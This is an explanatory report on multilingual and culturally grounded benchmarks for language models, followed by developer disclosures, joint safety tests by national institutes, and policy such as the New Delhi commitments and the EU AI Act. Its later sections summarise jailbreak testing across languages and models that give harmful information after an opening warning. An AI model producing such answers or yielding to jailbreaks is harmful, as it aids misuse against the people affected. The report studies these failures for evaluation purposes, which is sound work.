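The first method's threshold would flag about 5% of pairs by chance, so the 1.7% flagged for Global MMLU is not evidence of a leak. The older tests show much more evidence of leaks. On MGSM, the average quiz score was 44.0% for the English questions and 29.6% for the other languages, as one would expect if the English version had leaked most widely.

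But the quiz may also work less well in other languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the altered versions, and in Amharic it changed only about 6% of the text, so a low score there may mean only that the options were too similar to tell apart. The quiz's instructions also include the test's name, which can affect the score. When the team labeled the same 100 English questions first as AfriMGSM and then as MGSM, one model's score changed by 23 points.

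Leaked test questions are less of a concern when the strongest models get near-perfect scores on MGSM, because those models can solve much harder mathematics. When a small model scores highly on a translated test, or when the test covers facts, the score could depend much more on memorization.

### Adapting the questions

Adaptation, or transcreation, falls between translating a test and writing a new one. Test makers translate the parts that apply everywhere and replace the rest. For example, they might replace the girl scouts in an arithmetic problem with a local youth club, which leaves the answer unchanged.

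Small substitutions can change a question's difficulty. If only the currency is changed, a glass might cost 5 naira, which would puzzle a Nigerian reader because the price is unrealistically low. A realistic price in the thousands would make the arithmetic longer, so a lower score on the Nigerian version might reflect the larger numbers. Adapted questions therefore need a trial with local readers, and scores on them are only roughly comparable with scores on the English versions.

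When translators replace the subject of a question, scores on that question can no longer be compared across languages. A question about the Nigerian constitution may suit a Nigerian test better than one about the American constitution, but a model could know one and not the other. A test can still include both translated and replaced questions if its makers report the results separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend for culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions. The translated questions would measure how much worse a model does when the language changes, and the replaced questions would measure what it knows about the place.

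How much of a test needs replacing depends on the subject. In the MMLU sample, nearly all the science questions could be kept, but about two-thirds of the humanities questions depended on a particular place or culture. Almost every question on American law would need replacing, and people who know the local law would have to write the new ones.

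## Tests written in the region they cover

Test writers who live in a region can leave out topics such as American tax law and ask about things people there know. Their main difficulty is establishing the right answers. An arithmetic problem has the same answer everywhere, but no reference book lists what Ecuadorian children eat between lessons, and two Ecuadorians may disagree about it.

### How a question about daily life becomes a test item

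*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a test of everyday knowledge for 16 countries and regions, from the United States to Ethiopia, in 13 languages. At least two people from each place wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The team deleted duplicates and any question that made sense in only one country, translated the remaining 500, and found five people in each place to answer every question. Nearly all of these people had spent more than half their lives there.

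The writers' instructions included the example "When do people from [region X] typically have dinner?" Suppose three of the five local people answer 19:00, one answers 20:00 and one 20:30. A reviewer from the same place removes nonsensical answers and merges those that differ only in wording, such as "apple" and "apples". In the short-answer version, a model is right if it gives any of the three times but wrong if it answers 19:30, because the scoring program looks for an exact match. In the multiple-choice version, 19:00 is the right option because it has the most votes, and the wrong options are answers from other countries, perhaps 17:30 and 21:30.

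Five people are a small sample, and the most popular answer in *BLEnD* received an average of 3.16 of the five votes. If 55% of a country ate at 19:00 and 45% at 20:00, the chance that at least three of five random people would say 20:00 is about 41%, so the multiple-choice key would often mark the minority's answer as correct. With a 70–30 split, the chance falls to 16%. The short-answer version is less affected because it accepts any answer given by at least one of the five.

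Deleting questions that fit only one country makes the countries comparable, but it also removes much of what is distinctive about each. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 language-place pairs, mostly by translating the existing English questions. The Swedish part therefore has Swedish answers to questions that people in other countries chose.

### Everyday knowledge by country

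Myung's team tested 16 models in 2024. The average short-answer score in the local language was 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 42% for North Korea, 21% for northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. Language was part of the problem, because models did better in English when the local language had little digital text, as Amharic does in Ethiopia. For the other places, they did better in the local language.

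The 2026 edition adds answers from 17 more pairs of language and place. Ousidhoum and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as a baseline.

| Place and local language | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Australia, English | – | 72.0% | 90.3% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
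| Ecuador, Spanish | 53.2% | 61.2% | 99.2% |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |

The gap between France and Morocco is 47 points on local-language short answers and 12 on multiple choice. Australia is well ahead of Ecuador on short answers but nine points behind it on multiple choice. The wrong options come from other countries, so a model can often find the right answer by ruling out those that sound foreign. That may be easier for Ecuador than for Australia, whose habits resemble those of Britain and the United States. A developer could truthfully report Morocco's score as 85% using multiple choice or 31% using short answers.

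The short-answer scores can be too low because the scoring program has to recognise every grammatical form of a right answer. When one team in the 2026 competition had people re-mark its system's Persian answers, the score was 18 points higher than the program's. Low scores in languages with complex word forms are therefore probably due partly to the scoring. Ousidhoum's team kept exact matching because looser matching would accept answers that are close in meaning but wrong, such as "cake" when the right answer is "croissant".

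### Examinations

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. The questions come from exams, including university entrance papers, medical and legal licensing exams and driving tests, so an examining body had already decided each right answer. About 60% of the questions were new, and native speakers checked these against the original papers.

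OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 77% of the questions correctly. It averaged 71% in Greek but scored 54% on Greek medical licensing questions. In Persian it scored 43% on professional certification exams and over 66% on geography and sociology. These gaps reflect both local knowledge and difficulty, since licensing exams are hard everywhere. History allows a fairer comparison, because many countries have separate exams on national and world history. GPT-4o did better on world history than on national history in every language with both exams except Telugu, but the national exams may require more detailed knowledge.

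Romanou's team also found that part of the difference between languages came from the test settings. In some languages GPT-4o explained its reasoning before answering, and a short output limit cut the response off. Raising the limit from 50 to 512 tokens added 3 points on average, but 17 in Uzbek and 13 in Armenian.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, November 2026), the successor to INCLUDE, has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Thirty-two of the languages are African, which makes it the largest collection of factual questions in African languages so far. IrokoBench, an African-language suite from 2024, relied on translated tests such as AfriMGSM.

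The new test sorts questions into four kinds. Some have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics. Some have an answer that depends on the country, such as a speed limit. Some cover facts about a place that English reference works also record, such as a major historical event. The rest cover facts about a place that mainly local sources record, such as folk practices and minor historical figures. The table gives accuracy averaged over languages.

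| Model | Facts recorded worldwide, local language | Facts recorded locally, local language | Facts recorded locally, English | All questions, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 63.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 63.4% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 60.8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 67.3% |

Every model the team tested did worse on facts that mainly local sources record. A good score on widely known facts about a country is therefore a poor guide to a model's score on the rest. The size of the drop is less certain, because GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into the four kinds, and people who sorted a sample agreed with it 76% of the time. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, and it may have been more likely to label a fact local if it couldn't recall the fact reliably.

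The three commercial models in the table scored 6 to 12 points higher on local facts in the original language than in English. Translation errors could explain some of that gap, since GPT-5.5 also made the English versions. Questions that have the same answer everywhere give a rough estimate of this effect, because they need no local knowledge, and the models scored 1 to 6 points lower on them in English. Subtracting that loss leaves an advantage of 5 or 6 points for asking about local facts in the local language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which evaluated roughly 80 models, also found that models nearly always had better access to local knowledge in the local language, even though they were more proficient in English.

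Weaker models showed a different pattern in *INCLUDE-2.0*, where most open-weight models (those with published parameters) scored higher overall on the English versions. A developer who tests only in English could therefore underrate a strong model's knowledge of Ethiopia and overrate how well a weak one would serve Ethiopians.

### Facts that a text leaves unstated

Readers often need local knowledge that isn't in the text. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, June 2026) tests models for this knowledge with pairs of sentences from eight Southeast Asian countries. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One pair is "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall" and "Dan bought a bedding item." The second contradicts the first because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

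OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the sentences for these items on topics that annotators chose from Wikipedia, and 27 native speakers checked them, changing 8.9% of the labels. To remove pairs that a model could solve from the wording alone, the team ran two simple classifiers with no regional knowledge and kept only the pairs that both got wrong. About 2% of the drafts passed at first, and these became the normal set of 1,443 items. GPT-5.2 rewrote the failures under stricter rules, and later rounds produced 717 harder items.

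The scores below are F1, in the local language, for two of the 17 models.

| Country | Items, both sets | GPT-5.4, normal set | GPT-5.4, hard set | Gemini 3 Flash, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 221 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| Thailand | 349 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Indonesia | 390 | 93.2 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| Myanmar | 185 | 86.0 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Malaysia | 195 | 86.9 | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| Philippines | 331 | 90.2 | 70.7 | 77.4 |
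| Singapore (Tamil) | 424 | 87.8 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| Cambodia | 65 | 90.4 | 61.2 | 72.8 |

Cambodia's last place on the hard set is weak evidence. If about a third of its items are hard, as in the whole test, it has only about 20 hard items, and the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.8 on them in Khmer and 48.5 in English, a difference of around five items. Singapore's low score is more reliable because it has the most items. Tamil is not the cause of that low score, since GPT-5.4 did no better on the English version.

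Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because they lack knowledge of the region, but their prompting experiment only partly supports this. Adding the country and a topic summary to the prompt raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B by about three points on the normal set, but by less than one on the hard set. If missing facts were the main obstacle, supplying them should have helped more.

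The labels may be another cause. About half of the errors the team analysed in a related model were contradictions that the model had marked as "neither". In one case, the team counted wearing a scout uniform to a Thai ordination as a contradiction because it would be highly unusual. A model could know the custom and still reasonably answer that an unusual event is possible.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

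The original *BLEnD* questions can't show whether models have caught up on Ethiopia since 2024. Some systems in the 2026 competition had perfect or nearly perfect scores on places from the first edition, including China and Ethiopia. The questions have been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum's team thinks developers may have trained recent models on them, so it reports mainly the new places. On those, GPT-4.1's short-answer scores ranged from 31% for Morocco in Arabic to 85% for Singapore in English, a spread of 54 points. GPT-4's spread in 2024 was 57 points, but over different countries. Exam scores are also hard to compare across years. GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% in 2026 and GPT-4o scored 77% in 2024, but the newer test covers twice as many languages.

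A better comparison tests models of different ages on the same unpublished items. *SEA-NLI* allows this because Chomphooyod's team also tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. With Cambodia excluded, its normal-set scores ranged from 73.6 for Singapore to 90.2 for Vietnam, a gap of 16.5 points, compared with 9.3 for GPT-5.4. On the hard set the gap shrank much less, from 25.8 points to 22.2. Newer models therefore seem to have narrowed the gap between countries on the easier items but made little progress on the harder ones. The two models come from different companies, so this is only a rough measure of change over time.

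*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026) measured how closely models' predictions about everyday norms matched the norms in each society. GPT-5's correlation was 0.89 in the best-predicted of four regional groups and 0.78 in the worst. The gap barely narrowed with the later GPT-5.4, whose correlations were 0.86 and 0.76. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had gaps of 0.11 and 0.12.

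### Questions chosen because models failed them

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (November 2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, among them a Telugu screenwriter and a chess grandmaster, who wrote difficult questions in ten fields, such as law, food and literature. Test makers often discard easy questions so that a test stays useful as models improve. For each question, the experts also listed points that a good answer should include or avoid. Each point has a weight, and another model checks which ones an answer meets. An answer that meets points worth 7 out of 10 scores 70%.

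OpenAI tested each question on its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of them failed to answer acceptably. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, including 450 that both get right. If the makers keep only the 400 that A got wrong, B will score 150 out of 400, or 37.5%, and A will score zero, though they did equally well on the full set. In practice A would score slightly above zero, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

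OpenAI acknowledges that this could put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. It plans to use the test to measure improvement within one family of models, but the same effect can distort that comparison. GPT-4o was used to help select the questions, so GPT-4o's score is artificially low, and a later OpenAI model that wasn't used in the selection would seem to have improved more than it had.

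Filtering can also hide the regional differences that a local test is meant to find. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the draft questions in Hindi and 30% of those in Odia. If the makers keep only the questions it gets wrong, it will score close to zero in both languages, and the gap will disappear. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, but its reason is that the questions differ.

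The effect depends on which models do the filtering. The classifiers in *SEA-NLI* were much weaker than the models under test, so they mostly removed pairs that required no local knowledge. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models. It has 1,064 questions from native speakers in 11 language groups, and the team tried each question five times on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao. Reviewers rechecked any question that the models usually answered correctly, and could revise or replace it.

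Among the 21 models in the final test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with 67.9% correct and GPT-5.5 had 55.1%. No Gemini model took part in the selection, which may have widened this lead. But no Claude model took part either, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.1%, so the selection can't have determined the whole order. Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers, though by comparing them with an agreed key.

### Countries, communities and change

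Most of these tests treat a country as if it had one culture, but their own results show that this is too crude. On short-answer questions about Singapore, GPT-4.1 scored 85% in English, 81% in Mandarin, 77% in Malay and 65% in Tamil, each marked against answers from speakers of that language. It scored 39% in Tamil for Sri Lanka, so the score depends on both the country and the language. *CARTE* (2026) tested 35 models on France's 13 European regions and found a twelve-point gap between the best-known and least-known regions.

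Ousidhoum and colleagues accept that their use of "culture" is narrower than an anthropologist's, but reply that national borders make it feasible to find annotators and add more places. *BLEnD* does go below the national level, with separate answers from Assam, West Java and northern Nigeria. Finer divisions take more work, since every new region needs its own questions and annotators. The 1,064 questions in *MSQA* come to about 97 per language group, which gives each group a margin of error of about ten points. Even with 500 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of about four points, and GPT-4's gap between Spain and Mexico in *BLEnD* was only slightly larger.

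Habits and opinions also differ within a community and change over time. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used two international surveys with at least 500 respondents per question in each country. The share of Bangladeshis who called army rule very bad fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, so a test with one right answer would not show the change. The most common answer stayed the same for 68% of the questions where opinion had shifted.

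Saha's team instead asked models to predict the full spread of answers in each year. When opinion had shifted between the two years, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the survey from only one of those years in 80% to 87% of cases across the six models. This method preserves minority views, but it needs large surveys, which mostly cover attitudes and seldom cover things like what children eat at school.

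Another objection is that knowing facts about a place is different from understanding how people behave there. An exam tests what a government wants its citizens to learn, and *SEA-NLI* starts from topics that have a Wikipedia page. Chomphooyod and colleagues respond by claiming only that their test measures culture as knowledge, meaning whether a model can use a cultural fact to reach the right conclusion. *BLEnD* comes closer to testing behavior because its questions are about what people do, but the model still has to report a habit, not act on it.

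### Whether quiz scores predict useful answers

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, June 2026) tests whether models answer in the units used in the user's country, which a quiz about those units would not measure. For example, someone in Lyon who asks a chatbot about a thermometer in a photograph needs an answer in Celsius. The test consists of 4,992 English conversations with users from ten countries, each about an image. Some conversations contain clues to the user's country, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac or a phone number in the French format. The model then has to give a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, and is scored only on the unit.

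The team also asked the models separately to name the user's country. One clue raised accuracy from near zero to around 80%, and two clues made it almost perfect. The models' choice of unit improved much more slowly. Since the prompt had told them to suit the answer to the user, they were failing to use something they could work out. When the team told them to identify the country first and then answer, they chose the right unit at least as often as they identified the right country.

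A model could therefore do well on a quiz about France and still give a French user temperatures in Fahrenheit. Miao's team tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, and open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the size of the problem in the strongest models is unknown. Larger models came closer to closing the gap when they followed the step-by-step instructions, and ordinary reasoning helped even without those instructions. The unit scores may also slightly understate the models' ability, since human annotators doing the same task chose the expected unit only somewhat more than 85% of the time.

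The study shows that knowledge is not enough, but it doesn't measure how well quiz scores predict useful answers. That would require giving many models both kinds of test and checking whether those with higher quiz scores also adapt their answers better. *CultureForest* (2026) comes closer to this by posing each of its 5,378 items, from 53 countries and regions, as a multiple-choice question, separate yes-or-no judgements and an open question.

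A model's usefulness also depends on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. In *MSQA*, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.5% of questions correctly, compared with 55.1% for GPT-5.5. But Claude declined to answer 38.8% of the time and was wrong 21.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 was wrong 43.2% of the time. Despite its lower score, Claude may be the better model to ask about local mourning customs, where a confident mistake could offend a grieving family.

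## What developers report and governments ask for

Most people who choose a language model can't build a local test, so they depend on what its developer and the makers of benchmarks publish. These documents show which languages somebody tested and sometimes who labelled the answers. Gaps in them are weaker evidence that a test wasn't done, because companies also run tests they keep private.

### Data statements and datasheets

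In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement. The statement describes the variety of the language (American English, say, instead of just English), the time and place of the text, and the age, gender, ethnicity and native language of the people who produced it. It gives similar details for the annotators. Bender and Friedman also asked researchers who use a dataset to include a 60- to 100-word summary of its statement in their papers, so that anyone who reads a score can see whose language the dataset contains.

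Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for Waseem and Hovy's hate-speech tweets, some of which were about an Australian cooking contest. They could say only that the tweets included at least Australian and American English. A statement written after collection can't recover details that nobody recorded, but it lets readers know that the mix of countries is unknown.

In the same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for all kinds of data. A datasheet is a list of questions for the makers of a dataset. They have to state whether their sample represents the larger set it came from, for example in geographic coverage, as well as who collected the data and how much those people were paid. On representativeness, OLID's makers would have to report that half the tweets came from searches for six terms tied to American politics.

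Few benchmark makers supply these details. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 8 of their 51 multilingual benchmarks (16%) reported annotators' backgrounds, such as origin or education, and 17 (33%) disclosed their pay. These counts may be slightly low, because 22 of the 51 include existing datasets whose original papers may describe the annotators. Country is missing about as often as annotators' backgrounds. Nwatu and colleagues found direct evidence of a country for only 18.2% of dataset records.

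Without knowing where the annotators came from, a developer can't tell whether a low score on Singaporean posts comes from the model or from an answer key that South Africans wrote. The few benchmarks that documented their annotators in detail also tended to be the most grounded in local culture, probably because a team that recruits local people to write its questions has more reason to mention who they were.

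### What developers publish about their models

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gave scores on professionally translated MMLU questions in more than a dozen languages, including Arabic and Yoruba. Anthropic's announcements of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gave a single average for a multilingual MMLU.

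A model's score for a language doesn't show how well it performs in each country where the language is spoken. OpenAI, for example, reports one French score for users in Lyon, Dakar and Montreal. Some developers have also published tests for a single country, as OpenAI did with IndQA, but those scores can't be compared with scores for other countries.

In languages other than English, developers seem to do less safety work than general testing. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), developers rarely do safety training in these languages, and when they do, they cover only a few with plenty of digital text. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack are especially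 concentrated in English.

An industry body has little reason to understate its members' work, so this is fairly strong evidence about the industry. But it gives no figures for individual companies, and some may do much more than others. Public benchmarks don't fill the gap, since the survey by Uppadhyay and colleagues included only about 25 dataset-language pairs that tested safety, nearly all in languages with more digital resources.

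English test results may not apply to other languages even if a model behaves identically in all of them. Researchers measure dangerous help by uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. If the web contains little technical material in a language, the same answer adds more for someone who reads only that language. Uplift also depends on local law, because an answer that is low-risk in a country with strict controls on biological materials could be a real help in a country without them. The Forum therefore wants developers to measure, separately for each language, what people can find without a model. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since a failure could come from the model or from the filters around it.

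### Averages and lowest scores

The Forum advises developers to report results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of giving one overall score. A single score can hide differences between these groups.

| Region | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 500 | 94% | 90% |
| Europe | 300 | 92% | 90% |
| South Asia | 150 | 86% | 86% |
| West Africa | 50 | 52% | 82% |
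| All questions | 1,000 | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| Average of the four regions | – | 81% | 87% |
| Lowest region | – | 52% | 82% |

Model A scores higher across all questions because 80% of them concern North America and Europe. Giving each region equal weight puts model B ahead, but model A's 81% still sounds respectable, and only the last row shows that it fails nearly half the West African questions. With 50 questions, the margins of error on the two West African scores are ±14 and ±11 points, and the 30-point gap between the models is too large to be chance.

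Reporting the lowest score exaggerates the effect of bad luck. Suppose a model would answer 85% of questions correctly in each of 20 regions, and a test asks 50 questions about each. Chance alone will usually produce a lowest score of about 75%. With 500 questions per region, the lowest score would be about 82%. A developer that tests many regions with few questions each will therefore look worse than one that tests three regions thoroughly. Publishing the number of questions next to each score lets readers allow for this. The lowest score also covers only the regions in the test, so leaving out a difficult one can raise it.

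### Joint tests by national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and some of these have run joint tests in many languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exercise by institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. They tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts asked for help with crimes, plagiarism or other people's private information, or tried to get the model to break its rules (jailbreaking). Native speakers wrote or checked the translations, and human annotators judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

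On average, one model gave acceptable answers to 85.1% of prompts and the other to 73.7%, and results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of those in English. But at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Jailbreaks made up 251 of the 699 prompts in the full set. A model that answered half of those and 90% of the rest acceptably would still score 76% overall, so a good average for a language can hide a weakness, just as a good average across regions can.

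English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the best-performing other language beat English by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The institutes also used a third language model to judge the answers, a common way to avoid the cost of human annotators. Its verdicts differed from the human ones on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the automated judge rated it acceptable. If all the Japanese disagreements were of this kind, a developer relying on the automated judge would overstate the tested model's safety in Japanese by 19 points. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking automated judges separately in each language.

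The Cantonese part of the test shows why a language test should specify a place as well as a language. The Canadian team translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so under Canadian law. The same answers could have received different marks in Hong Kong.

A second exercise by the same group of governments tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models handled 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. The overall rate of safe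 behavior was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only because of the larger model. The team found no consistent pattern between languages.

These results can't be used to rank the languages. With 158 tasks, the margin of error around a score of 35% is about seven points, and the team ran each test only once. Some low scores also reflect a lack of skill, since a model could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly. Translation made this worse, because a tool stopped working if its translated name no longer matched the name in the task. Automated judgments differed from human ones on 15% to 41% of tasks, and the automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

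The institutes chose languages in which they had expertise, so neither exercise included Spanish or Arabic. The first test used models from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, though the difficulties with translation and automated judging probably remain. The institutes have continued to work on methods, and UK AISI (2026) describes a best-practice document on evaluation from their network, which also includes the United States.

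Singapore has asked people to search for language models' failures in their own languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes. This is a good way to find problems that a translated test would miss, such as prejudice against a group that exists in only one country. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter these problems, because the participants were trying to produce them.

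### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI companies. One is to publish anonymised figures on how people use AI. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", aims to make AI systems effective across languages, cultures and real-world uses. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), companies will work with governments and local organisations to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages and cultures, "while preserving flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

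Under that flexible description, a company could seemingly either translate an English test into ten languages or pay people in ten countries to write new ones. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, reports that the usage figures are due by the next summit, but gives no such deadline for the language tests.

It names 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 13. It also notes that the governments' summit declaration never used the word "safety", which appeared 15 times in the declaration from the first summit in 2023. The language pledge is therefore mainly about making AI useful to more people, and a company could meet it without testing whether its model refuses dangerous requests in Telugu.

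Reactions were mixed. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control over AI.

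In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), a group of researchers and advocates for language rights, welcomed the pledge but feared that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to allow tests by outsiders whom the companies have not chosen. They also point out that a health test translated from a country where tuberculosis is rare may leave out what Indian patients ask about the disease. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project avoided this in a test called Samiksha by working with Indian community health workers, who know which words patients use.

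Companies would lose some control under independent testing. There are also reasons to keep some tests private, because published questions can leak into training data and questions about weapons could be dangerous. But a company can keep its questions secret and still publish its scores by language, the number of questions and a description of who wrote them.

Companies have so far published little that shows whether they are keeping the pledge. Anthropic announced at the summit that it would develop locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. The Frontier Model Forum's paper, published in July, cites the pledge and suggests full testing for priority languages, basic testing for some others and a minimum safety standard for the rest. It includes no scores for any company's models.

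The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of the G7. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* accepts reports at any time, and those submitted by 1 September 2026 will feed into its next review. But Brookings found that the format makes it hard to compare companies' reports. A buyer in Kenya might therefore learn that two companies test in Kiswahili without learning which model does better.

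### Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further and addressed geography in law. Under Article 10(4) of its AI Act, the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing credit and marking exams. The developer of a tool that ranks job applicants in Portugal, for example, could not assume that Brazilian CVs are suitable data just because they are also in Portuguese.

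As passed in 2024, the Act required most high-risk systems to comply by 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this deadline, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment tools.

The rule would not apply to most of the detectors in the earlier experiments, because content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Developers must also work out for themselves how much Portuguese data is enough. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting is presumed to comply, with no minimum score for any region. Developers must tell organisations that use a high-risk system how accurate it is, including, where appropriate, for particular groups of people. They don't have to publish a score for each country, so a Portuguese employer might see figures that are not available to job applicants.
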